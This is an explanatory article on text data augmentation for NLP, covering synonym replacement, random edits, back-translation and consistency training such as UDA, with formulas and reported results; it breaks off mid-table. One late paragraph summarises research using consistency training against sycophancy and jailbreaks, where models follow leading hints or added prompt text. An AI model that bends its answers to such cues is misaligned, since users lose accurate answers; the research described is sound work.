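# Text data augmentation for robustness in language processing: synonym replacement, random edits and back-translation compared

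## What text augmentation is and what it is meant to fix

Text data augmentation makes new training examples for natural language processing (NLP) out of existing ones. A program takes a text that already has a correct answer attached (a label), changes the wording, and adds the changed text to the training set, usually with the same label. *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (Feng, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) defines data augmentation more broadly, as any way of making training data more diverse without collecting more of it. The best-known methods for text replace words with synonyms, make small random edits, or translate a sentence into another language and back. They appeal mostly because labelled text takes money and time to produce, and a model trained on too little of it, or on too narrow a range, fails on inputs that a human reader would find no harder than the ones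 it gets right.

### Labelled examples and three tasks

Supervised training uses a set of inputs, each paired with its correct output, called the label. An algorithm runs the model on these examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels. It adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss. Researchers then test the model on examples they held back from training. If those examples come from the same source as the training data, the share the model answers correctly is its in-distribution accuracy.

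Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for instance, should label "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" as negative.

In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a widely used dataset of this kind, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity".

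In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, built by asking paid workers to write new sentences for photo captions. In the workers' instructions, the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards a sentence about puppies chasing a stick, which might or might not be true. When other workers relabelled a sample of the pairs, individual judgements agreed with the majority label 89% of the time, so whether two pairs have the same label can be slightly uncertain even before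 any rewording.

Scoring is a plain count of correct labels for classification and NLI. Spans of text need something more forgiving, and Rajpurkar and colleagues used two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for overlap. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of words, takes precision P (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) and recall R (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction), and combines them as

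F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the prediction is "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. With the article dropped, the reference has four words and the prediction has two, both correct, so P = 1, R = 1/2 and F1 = 2/3. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used, and the final score is the average over all questions. People answering SQuAD questions reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, and most of their misses were partial matches like this one, so an exact match score in the sixties is less bad than it sounds.

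### Overfitting, and what pretraining changed

A model overfits when it learns quirks specific to its training examples and then does much worse on new examples, even from the same source. Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate feature for every word and every pair of adjacent words in the hypothesis, and for many pairings of a premise word with a hypothesis word. It was right on 99.7% of the training examples and 78.2% of the test examples. The first SQuAD model, a logistic regression with 180 million features, had an F1 of 91.7% on its training data and 51.0% on held-out questions.

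Those datasets were large, and the trouble is usually worse with small ones. In *EDA*, the paper that introduced the Easy Data Augmentation recipe, Wei and Zou (2019) trained two kinds of neural network on five classification tasks. Without augmentation, average accuracy was 87.8% on the full training sets and 76.9% on 500 examples. Augmentation is meant to recover part of that difference. For example, if the training reviews contain "dreadful" but not "awful", copying a review and replacing "dreadful" with "awful" gives the model an example of the missing word without anybody having to label a new review.

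Pretraining supplies much of the same evidence in a different way. A pretrained model first trains on very large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, a well-known model from 2018, learns to predict a hidden word in a sentence from the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained parameters using labelled examples of one task. With the large language models that followed, users can often skip fine-tuning and put the instructions in a prompt.

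A pretrained model has already processed "awful" and "dreadful" in many similar contexts before it is trained on labelled reviews, so a synonym swap has less to add. Wei and Zou warned that EDA might bring little to pretrained models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EDA, applied naively to large language models, often makes them worse on most tasks, and attributes this to disturbed word statistics and broken long-range dependencies. Much of the older enthusiasm for augmentation is based on models trained from scratch, so readers need to check which kind of model produced a reported gain.

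### Why images came first

Augmentation was routine in computer vision well before it was in NLP. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is mirrored or cropped. *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, 2019) describes how the designers of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from each training image, flipped them horizontally and altered their colour intensities. This enlarged the dataset by a factor of 2,048 and, according to the survey, reduced the error rate by over 1%.

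Even with images, a transformation can change the correct label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar call the likelihood that a transformation leaves the label correct its "safety", and they point out that every image transformation changes the label if it is applied strongly enough.

Text augmentation, unlike image augmentation, has no obvious weak setting. One can brighten a photograph by one per cent, but no word is one per cent away from "good". Pluščec and Šnajder (2023) note in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* that changing one word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence. The standard example is a stray "not". Which changes are safe also depends on the task. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in a restaurant review doesn't change the sentiment, but if the passage has to answer the question "Where is the restaurant?", the replacement makes the stored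 answer wrong. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, connect the lack of universal rules for changing text safely with the small amount of research on text augmentation before 2019.

Wei and Zou give a sentence from a film review and altered versions of it. The table shows these beside a back-translation that was invented for illustration rather than produced by a translation system.

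| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| Synonym replacement | exchanges some words for listed synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
| Random insertion | puts a synonym of some word in a random place | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
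| Random swap | exchanges the positions of two words | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| Random deletion | drops words at random | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |
| Back-translation (invented) | translates into another language and back | A sad but excellent human comedy that unfolds on the byways of life. |

All of the edits introduce flaws. Synonym replacement chose "backward", a synonym for the wrong sense of "back", and random deletion changed the subject of the sentence from a comedy to a person. But a classifier that only has to decide whether the critic liked the film can still use the word "superior", which appears in all of Wei and Zou's versions. Back-translation is the only method in the table that normally changes a sentence's grammar as well as its words. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning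 in NLP* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2021) accordingly rates paraphrasing high in diversity, and synonym replacement and random edits low.

The edits that best preserve meaning may not help models most. Pluščec and Šnajder class random swap and random deletion as edits that do not preserve the label, but they cite an earlier survey in which those two improved models more than synonym replacement and insertion did.

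### Three goals under one name

Papers on augmentation often claim to improve "robustness", but the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) found that the word has a variety of definitions. It covers at least three different goals, which a sentiment classifier trained on a few hundred restaurant reviews can illustrate.

- **Less overfitting.** The classifier should do better on restaurant reviews it has not seen. The measure is in-distribution accuracy.
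- **Stability under rewording.** If somebody rephrases a review without changing what it means, the classifier's output should stay the same.
- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.** The classifier should also be right about reviews of laptops, or about restaurant reviews from a website with a different style.

Let f(x) be the model's output on a text x with correct label y. Both kinds of accuracy are the probability that f(x) = y, and they differ only in where the test pairs (x, y) come from. Stability is the probability that f(x̂) = f(x), where x̂ is a rewording of x. Stability does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that outputs "positive" for every text is perfectly stable but useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced *CheckList*, a testing method that includes tests of stability, in which the prediction should stay the same when the tester perturbs the input. Other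 researchers measure accuracy on the perturbed texts instead, which mixes stability with correctness.

A model could meet one of these goals and miss another. For example, a classifier may treat "awful" and "dreadful" alike in every sentence but fail to recognise "runs hot" as a complaint about a laptop. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) measured all three goals on the same models, which few other studies had done. For NLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on SNLI, with and without an equal quantity of EDA-edited examples. For question answering, they fine-tuned BERT on Natural Questions, another dataset of questions with passages. The entries below are percentages, with accuracy for NLI and exact match for question answering.

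| Task | In-distribution, without → with augmentation | OOD average, without → with | Perturbed inputs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 89.6 → 87.2 | 61.74 → 63.14 | 79.65 → 79.97 |
| Question answering | 63.76 → 63.84 | 32.91 → 32.35 | 59.54 → 60.50 |

In NLI, augmentation lowered scores by more than two points on familiar data and raised them by a little over one point on unfamiliar data. In question answering, scores rose on perturbed questions but fell slightly on other datasets. Several of these differences are under one point, and another training run might reverse them. The paper is also inconsistent about the method used for question answering. Its text describes EDA edits of the question, but its table of methods lists question generation, which is a different technique.

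Nearly all of the average OOD gain in NLI comes from HANS, a test set designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Its pairs are made from templates, and the premise and hypothesis in each pair share their words. Augmentation added between four and five points on each of its three parts. On the seven other OOD measures, the gains and losses almost cancel. On perturbed inputs, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.1% for sentences altered by EDA's own edits but fell from 81.3% to 77.7% for sentences with swapped characters, so the model became more robust mainly to the type of change it had trained on.

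The goals are related, though. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Gokhale and colleagues found that OOD accuracy and resistance to perturbation rose together as the training set grew. But a gain in one is not enough to infer a gain in the other in a particular case. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested more than 20 models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* and concluded that some out-of-domain test sets are of little use for measuring robustness, so even a real gain in OOD accuracy may mean little if the test was too easy.

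## From an invariance of the task to a training objective

An invariance of a task is a kind of change to the input that should not alter the correct output. In sentiment classification, for example, replacing "awful" with "dreadful" in a restaurant review should not change the label. A training algorithm can use this knowledge only if someone builds it into the training examples or the loss. Both approaches depend on the rewording leaving the correct answer unchanged, which is hard to guarantee for text.

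### Which rewordings are valid

An augmentation function is a rule, usually random, that turns a training text x into a new text x̂, and q(x̂ | x) is the probability of getting x̂ from x. For synonym replacement, q covers the versions of a sentence with one or more words exchanged. For back-translation, it covers everything the two translation systems might produce between them. Let f*(x) be the correct label, which a perfect classifier would output. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, call an augmentation function valid if every text it can produce has the same correct label as the original:

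f*(x̂) = f*(x) whenever q(x̂ | x) > 0.

Changes that meet this condition are label-preserving. The condition is looser than paraphrase because the meaning can change as long as the label doesn't. "The soup was cold" and "The waiter was rude" mean different things, but both are negative, so exchanging one for the other is valid for sentiment. The condition is still very strict, because a single output that changes the label violates it. No common text method satisfies it fully, and people use the methods anyway in the hope that failures are rare.

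Validity also depends on the task, as the example of replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" showed. The entries below are rules of thumb, and most have exceptions.

| Edit | Sentiment | Topic | NLI | Extractive question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | Usually safe | Usually safe, except for technical terms | Less safe: a slightly narrower or broader word can turn entailment into neutral | Usually safe in the question; in the passage, only outside the answer |
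| Remove a negation | Usually reverses the label | Safe | Usually changes the label | Can change the answer or leave the question without one |
| Change the word order | Often safe | Safe | Unsafe: "the dog chased the cat" does not entail "the cat chased the dog" | Unsafe in the passage, where it can break up the answer |
| Exchange one name for another | Usually safe | Safe unless the name gives away the topic | Usually safe if both sentences change together | Unsafe if the name is the answer, unless the stored answer changes too |

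The last entry describes an equivariance. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish invariances, where f(g(x)) = f(x) for a transformation g, from equivariances, where f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)) and the output has to change in a matching way. For instance, replacing a place name in the passage requires the same replacement in the stored answer. Augmentation can use equivariances too, but the program then has to edit the text and the label together.

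Xie and colleagues adapted their augmentation to topic classification because a topic often depends on a few keywords, and back-translation gives little control over which words survive. For DBpedia, a topic dataset based on Wikipedia, they therefore replaced only words with low TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection as a whole, so the keywords mostly stay. The same method would be a poor choice for sentiment classification, because "not" is common across texts and its low score makes it one of the likelier words to be replaced.

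Augmentation can even more easily make labels wrong in tasks that label every word. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, note that the words of a back-translated sentence don't line up with the original labels. They instead used BERT to replace single words, and in one sentence from a news dataset this replaced the name "Antoine" with "he". The new sentence is grammatical, but the dataset does not count "he" as a named entity, so the original label is now wrong.

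### The augmented risk

Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a text x with label y. Then

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The augmented empirical risk replaces each loss with its average over the rewordings of that text, all with the original label:

R_aug(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(θ; x̂, yᵢ)], where x̂ is a random draw from q(x̂ | xᵢ).

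A review has too many possible rewordings to list, so a program draws m copies of each text and averages over them. It can draw new copies at every training step, or make them once and store them. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that training with fresh copies amounts to stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each based on a random part of the data) on the full augmented risk. Storing the copies is more practical when a slow translation system produces them. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, give some theoretical support for storing copies. They prove that, for finite and well-behaved sets of transformations, a fixed random sample can replace the whole set, and that the sample's size need only grow with the logarithm of the number of transformations.

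An older name for the idea is vicinal risk minimisation, which Chapelle and colleagues introduced in 2000. Ordinary empirical risk puts all its weight on the exact training points. Vicinal risk spreads each point's weight over its vicinity, the set of nearby inputs that plausibly have the same label, and augmentation draws samples from that vicinity. For numerical data, the vicinity can be the point plus small random noise. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) explain in *SSMBA* that an image's vicinity consists of shifted, rotated or recoloured versions, but that a sentence's vicinity is much harder to define because few simple transformations of text reliably preserve meaning. Choosing q defines this vicinity, and synonym lists and translation systems define it differently.

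### Why averaging over rewordings should help

A training set is a random sample. Another sample of the same size would give a different average loss for the same parameters, and training on it would produce a somewhat different model. Augmentation can reduce this dependence on which sample was drawn.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee make the argument precise. Let X be a random labelled example, let gX be the same example after a transformation g, and let h(X) be any number computed from it, such as the loss of a fixed model. Let h̄(X) be the average of h(gX) over all transformations. They assume exact invariance, meaning that transformed examples have exactly the same distribution as untransformed ones. Then h̄ has the same mean as h, and

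Var h(X) = Var h̄(X) + E[Var h(gX)].

The variance in the last term is over the choice of g with X held fixed. So the total variance consists of a part between examples and a part within each example's set of variants. Averaging over the variants removes only the second part.

Take two sentences with two variants each, all four equally likely, and suppose that a model's losses on them are as follows.

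| | First variant | Second variant | Average | Variance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Sentence B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The four losses have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.0875. Of that variance, 0.0625 comes from the difference between the two sentence averages, 0.7 and 0.2, and the other 0.025 is the average variance within a sentence. If the training set contains n independent examples, the variance of the average loss is therefore 0.0875/n without augmentation and 0.0625/n with it. Getting the same reduction from new data would take 1.4 times as many original examples. Adding more variants cannot reduce the variance further, because they do not change the difference between A and B.

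The formula also holds for a limited number of copies, with a smaller reduction in variance. Chen, Dobriban and Lee recommend choosing transformations under which the model's gradients vary a lot. If the model already treats a synonym swap as no change, the gradients barely vary under the swap, so augmenting with it removes almost no variance. This fits the disappointing record of simple edits with pretrained models. The argument concerns a single distribution, so it does not guarantee any benefit on test data from another source, which may differ in ways that no rewording of the training set reproduces.

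### Where text departs from the theory

The theorem assumes that the transformations form a group, which means that one can combine and undo them without leaving the set. Rotations of an image form a group, but text edits don't. Deleting more words can't restore one that is already gone, and a chain of near-synonyms can end far from the meaning of the original word. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, note that one can train on an augmented risk with any set of transformations. Without a group, however, there is no guarantee that this can only help.

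Exact invariance is the more serious problem, because it requires the edited texts to be as common as the originals as well as correctly labelled. The random swap that turned "the back roads of life" into "roads back the of life" arguably left the critic's opinion intact, but hardly any critic would write the second phrase. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that when the invariance is only approximate, averaging still reduces variance but adds a bias, because training now optimizes a slightly different objective. They bound the bias by a measure of how far the edited data lie from the real data, and conclude that augmentation may not always help.

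This balance depends on the number of training sentences, n. The reduction in variance shrinks as 1/n, while the bias stays constant. Suppose the edits in the example above also shift the average loss by 0.02. The shift adds 0.0004 to the squared error for any n, and the reduction in variance is 0.025/n. The two are equal at n = 62.5, so the augmented estimate is worse from 63 sentences onwards. The numbers are invented, but imperfect edits should generally be most useful when labelled data are scarce, and they can do harm when data are plentiful.

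Wrong labels are the most obvious source of bias, and their share is easy to calculate. Suppose that all the original labels are correct and that a fraction r of the augmented texts carry a wrong one. With m copies per original, the share of wrong labels in the whole training set is

mr / (m + 1).

If r is 10%, then 16 copies per original give 1.6/17, or about 9.4% wrong labels, 4 copies give 0.4/5, or 8%, and a single copy gives 5%. Making fewer copies is therefore a weak remedy for label noise, and it is better to lower r with gentler edits or a filter.

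The kind of error matters at least as much as the rate. If 9.4% of labels are wrong at random in a task with two labels, the correct label is still the more common one for every sort of text, and a model with enough data can learn it. But augmentation errors tend to follow a pattern. A program that sometimes deletes "not" and keeps the label will repeat the same mistake, which can teach a model to ignore negation. Ng and colleagues get around the validity condition by training a first model on the original data and using it to label the new texts. This catches some of the changed labels but also passes on the first model's own errors. They tuned the choice between old and new labels for each dataset.

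### Added examples or a penalty for disagreement

Minimising the augmented risk is the simpler way to use rewordings. It adds the reworded copies to the training set and changes nothing else. People still do this with large language models. *RoParQ* (2025) presents a benchmark and a fine-tuning method for paraphrased questions, and reports that the method makes small models about as consistent as much larger ones. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) includes experiments that fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on difficult paraphrases of questions, with the ordinary loss on the correct answer.

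A model trained on variants of a text can still treat them differently. Lyle and colleagues stress that training aims for a low average loss over the variants, which a model can achieve without being invariant. For example, a classifier might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a positive review and 0.6 for its paraphrase. Both answers are correct and the loss is modest, but the change in wording lowered the probability by 0.35. Their experiments also show that learned invariance can fail outside the training distribution.

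Consistency training acts on that difference directly by adding a loss term that grows as the model's predictions on a text and on its augmented version move apart. The term doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled texts. For the same reason, it is useless alone. A model that gives every text the same prediction minimizes this term, just as the always-positive classifier is perfectly stable. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about medical images, training on paraphrased questions with only a consistency loss led the model to answer every question identically, for example always "Yes". Adding an ordinary loss on the correct answers fixed this.

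### Unsupervised Data Augmentation

The best-known use of consistency training with text augmentation is Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019. Others had already trained models to give the same prediction after small random disturbances of the input. UDA uses realistic rewordings instead, mostly back-translations. Its loss has two parts:

J(θ) = E[−log p_θ(f*(x₁) | x₁)] + λ E[CE(p_θ̃(y | x₂), p_θ(y | x̂₂))].

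The first part is the usual loss on labelled texts x₁, where p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y for text x. The second part uses unlabelled texts x₂ and rewordings x̂₂ drawn from q. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed first distribution is smallest when the second distribution equals the first. The weight λ was 1 in most of the experiments. θ̃ is a frozen copy of the current parameters, so the algorithm moves the prediction on the rewording towards the prediction on the original and not the other way round.

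Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for an unlabelled review and 0.6 for its back-translation. The cross-entropy is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.592. It would be 0.500 if the second probability were also 0.8, so the disagreement adds 0.092. The calculation does not use the review's true label.

Since the model's own predictions serve as targets, bad predictions could reinforce themselves. Xie and colleagues add three safeguards:

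- **A confidence mask.** The consistency loss skips any text for which the model's highest probability is below a threshold. The thresholds they report, 0.8 and 0.5, are for image datasets.
- **Sharpening.** They make the target distribution more extreme before comparing. With their setting for images, a target of 0.8 against 0.2 becomes about 0.97 against 0.03.
- **Gradual release of the labelled data.** With 20 labels and many thousands of unlabelled texts, a model soon memorises the labels. So the algorithm leaves a labelled example out of the loss while the model's probability for its correct label exceeds a ceiling, and the ceiling rises during training.

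The third one can determine whether UDA helps at all. On Yelp reviews with one to five stars, a network trained from scratch with 2,500 labels had an error rate of 50.80% without UDA, 41.35% with UDA, and 50.81% with UDA but without the gradual release.

The diversity of the paraphrases also needs tuning. A translation system can choose each word at random according to its probability, with a temperature that sets how often it picks less probable words. At temperature 0, where the system always picks the most probable word, Xie and colleagues got valid paraphrases that were all identical. At 1, the paraphrases were very diverse but barely readable. Values between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best, which suggests that it is worth accepting some invalid paraphrases to get more variety.

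They explain the benefit of unlabelled text with a graph. Each possible text is a node, and an edge joins two texts if the augmentation function can turn one into the other. They assume that every change is reversible. If all changes are valid, no edge connects texts with different labels, so each connected component has a single correct label. Adding augmented copies of a labelled text spreads its label to the direct neighbours. Consistency training can spread it further, from neighbour to neighbour, until it covers the component, so one labelled text per component is enough.

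Suppose there are K components, and a random text falls into component i with probability Pᵢ. A new text in component i remains undecided only if none of the N labelled texts is in the same component, which has probability (1 − Pᵢ)^N. The chance that no label reaches a new text is therefore

Σᵢ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)^N.

With 20 labels and 10 components of equal size, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 100 equal components, it is 82%. A more diverse augmentation function adds edges, so there are fewer components and fewer labels are needed. A number of labels proportional to K/ε keeps the failure rate on the order of ε, according to the paper's theorem.

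The published proof contains a small error. It assumes that components of equal size are the worst case, but with two components and 20 labels, a split of 1/21 and 20/21 gives a failure rate of about 1.8%, compared with one in a million for an even split. The theorem still holds, because P(1 − P)^N is never more than 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.718, so the sum is at most K/(eN). The assumption that every edge is valid is a bigger worry. A single edge between a positive and a negative review, such as one created by deleting "not", merges two components, and labels can then spread into the wrong class. A bad copy adds only one wrong label in the added-examples method, but in consistency training it can affect everything connected to it, which is a good reason to have the confidence mask.

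UDA's most famous result is a 4.20% error rate with 20 labelled examples on IMDb, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews. The same table shows how much pretraining contributed to this result.

| Starting model | Error without UDA (%) | Error with UDA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 43.27 | 25.23 |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.40 | 5.45 |
| BERT, larger version | 11.72 | 4.78 |
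| Larger BERT, further pretrained on unlabelled film reviews | 6.50 | 4.20 |

The larger BERT had an error rate of 4.51% after fine-tuning on all 25,000 labelled reviews. UDA came close to that with 20 labels, but it also had the text of those 25,000 reviews, without their labels, and further unlabelled text. The result therefore shows what unlabelled text from the right source can do, and a project with only 20 reviews cannot be expected to match it. Finer distinctions were also harder. On five-star Yelp ratings, the best UDA model had an error rate of 32.08% with 2,500 labels, while BERT had 29.32% with 650,000.

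### Random words and no unlabelled text

Much of the improvement that Xie and colleagues reported may not depend on good paraphrases. On five-star Yelp, replacing random words with other random words reduced the error rate from 50.80% to 43.38%, nearly four fifths of the improvement from back-translation.

Lowell and colleagues followed this up in 2020 on four classification datasets, with ten labelled examples per class. Their augmentation function replaces each word with 30% probability, drawing the replacement at random from the whole vocabulary without regard to grammar or meaning. On IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews, it matched or beat back-translation. On the fourth dataset, about the findings of clinical trials, UDA with back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points lower than plain supervised training, probably because the translation systems had not been trained on scientific text. Random replacement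 scored 6 points higher than plain training.

Random replacement succeeds even though it does about as little to preserve the label as an edit can. Lowell and colleagues suggest that this is because diversity matters more than validity for this kind of training. Redundancy probably helps too. The IMDb reviews in the experiments of Ng and colleagues average 296 tokens (words or pieces of words), so about 200 would remain unchanged, which is usually plenty to tell whether the critic liked the film. In MNLI, an NLI dataset, the average input has only 36 tokens, and a single replacement can change the label. The good results for random replacement come from classification, mostly of long reviews, so it would be rash to assume they extend to NLI.

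Lowell and colleagues also found that consistency training can work without unlabelled text. They applied the consistency loss to the labelled examples alone, repeating them many times, and still improved on plain training in every classification experiment except back-translation on the clinical trials. The improvement was between 20% and 48% of what they got with the full unlabelled set. When they first pretrained BERT further on the unlabelled IMDb reviews, the share on that dataset rose from 22% to 74%, because the model had already gained much of the benefit of the unlabelled text during pretraining.

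They also found that with so few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which examples are labelled. The headline results don't show this. On the Amazon reviews, accuracy after plain training differed by 17.8 points between the best and worst of five random selections. With the consistency loss on labelled data only, the range was 21.4 points. Large amounts of unlabelled text narrowed it considerably. A single result with 20 labels is therefore weak evidence for or against a method.

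### Consistency losses with large language models

Those experiments are dated in that they used BERT and labels for a narrow task, but the consistency loss is still widely used. Pres and colleagues argue that it should become a standard part of training language models, with an objective that consists of an ordinary objective plus λ times a score for the consistency of answers to related inputs, such as paraphrases. The main change is in the input, since researchers now often vary the wording of a prompt.

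Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, did this without correct labels. They put each training question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and trained the model to give the majority answer for every template, with extra loss terms that draw uncertain predictions towards confident ones. They left out questions without a majority answer, much as UDA's mask leaves out uncertain texts. Across 11 datasets, including several for NLI, agreement between templates rose by 11.62 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, and average F1 rose by 8.94. An earlier method that pulled all predictions, good and bad, towards their average slightly reduced agreement.

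The majority is not always right, though. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the model became slightly more consistent in its mistakes, with agreement rising from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Sometimes the extra loss has no measurable effect. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a test on a classifier of user requests, with copies made by swapping, deleting and repeating words. Accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within the noise. The paper explains that the classifier's ordinary training already draws examples of the same class together, which left little for a consistency loss to add. The crude edits may also have added some noise.

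Other work applies the loss to text added to a prompt. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without additions such as leading questions, which made it less sensitive to them. Here the invariance is a claim about how a model should behave, and it can be wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four such methods with hints like "I believe the answer is B". All four made two models less likely to follow a wrong hint. The effect was strongest when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even on questions that the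 model could not answer without help. All four training objectives reach their minimum when the model ignores the hint, whether the hint is right or wrong.

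## Synonym replacement

Synonym replacement is one of the oldest ways of augmenting text. Bayer and colleagues trace it to a 2011 system for recognising time expressions, where it slightly lowered F1 on all three test sets. Candidate replacements have become much better since then, moving from dictionary entries to suggestions from large language models. But the gains in accuracy have mostly shrunk, because the models trained on the augmented text have changed too.

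### The procedure

Suppose the training text is the positive review "The actors were fantastic". The program first decides which words it may replace. Most versions don't replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "were". Stop lists often include "not", so skipping them can also protect negations. Some programs also skip names, or replace only adjectives and adverbs.

Synonym replacement also requires choosing how many words to replace. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), Zhang, Zhao and LeCun draw the number r at random, with a probability proportional to pʳ, where p is 0.5. If r starts at 1, half of the copies have one changed word, a quarter have two and an eighth have three, however long the text is. Replacing only a few words limits the damage from bad synonyms. If each replacement had a 5% chance of making the label wrong,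 independently of the others, the label would stay correct about 90% of the time after two replacements, but only about 60% of the time after ten.

The program then looks up candidate replacements, usually in WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Wei and Zou use WordNet for the synonym operation in EDA. WordNet lists base forms, so the program has to look up "actor" rather than "actors". In an example from Kobayashi's *Contextual Augmentation* (2018), the synonyms found for "actor" are "histrion", "player", "thespian" and "role player".

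EDA then picks one of the synonyms at random. Zhang and colleagues used a thesaurus, derived from WordNet, that ranks synonyms by how close they are to the word's most common meaning. They chose the synonym at rank s with probability proportional to qˢ. With q = 0.5, this selects the first synonym about half the time and the second about a quarter of the time. The ranking is the same for every sentence, even when the sentence uses the word in a rarer sense.

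Finally, the new word has to fit the sentence grammatically. "Player" needs a plural ending if it replaces a plural noun, and replacing "awful" with "dreadful" in "an awful film" means changing "an" to "a". Some programs skip this step, including the one in Wang and Yang's *That's So Annoying!!!* (2015), which turns "Being late is terrible" into "Be behind are bad".

### Thesauruses, embeddings and language models

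Zhang and colleagues tested their thesaurus on seven datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million training examples, using eight convolutional networks (CNNs), which classify a text by detecting short local patterns. Adding synonyms lowered the error rate in 49 of the 56 comparisons, but the median reduction was only about a quarter of a percentage point. An earlier version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), remarks that models trained on such large datasets hardly need augmentation. However, dataset size does not explain the small gain well, because thesaurus synonyms made no difference on average in Kobayashi's experiments on six datasets of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 examples.

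One problem is that few words have a close synonym. Word embeddings offer more candidates. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm learns from the other words that occur near it in a large text collection. The similarity of two words with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

and the candidates for a word are its nearest neighbours by this measure. This also works for slang, and for languages that have plenty of text but no large thesaurus.

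Wang and Yang classified 3,375 tweets about annoying behaviour into 60 categories. They replaced words with their five nearest neighbours in an embedding space, which made the training set five times as large. The F1 of a logistic regression on single words rose from 0.341 to 0.365 with vectors trained on Google News, but only to 0.344 with vectors trained on Urban Dictionary. The replacements produced ungrammatical text such as "Be behind are bad", but this did no harm because the classifier ignored word order.

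A language model can propose words that fit the sentence. Kobayashi trained one that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. For "actors" in "the actors are fantastic", suitable replacements include "characters", "movies", "stories" and "songs". None of these is a synonym, but the review stays positive with any of them, which is all the validity condition requires. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (Wu, Lv and colleagues, 2018) does the same with BERT, whose pretraining consists largely of predicting masked words. The method masks one or two words per sentence and replaces them with BERT's predictions.

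Both papers also report results for a version in which the language model receives the sentence's label along with the context. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the same six classification datasets for a CNN and a recurrent network (RNN), which processes text word by word.

| Source of replacement words | CNN | RNN |
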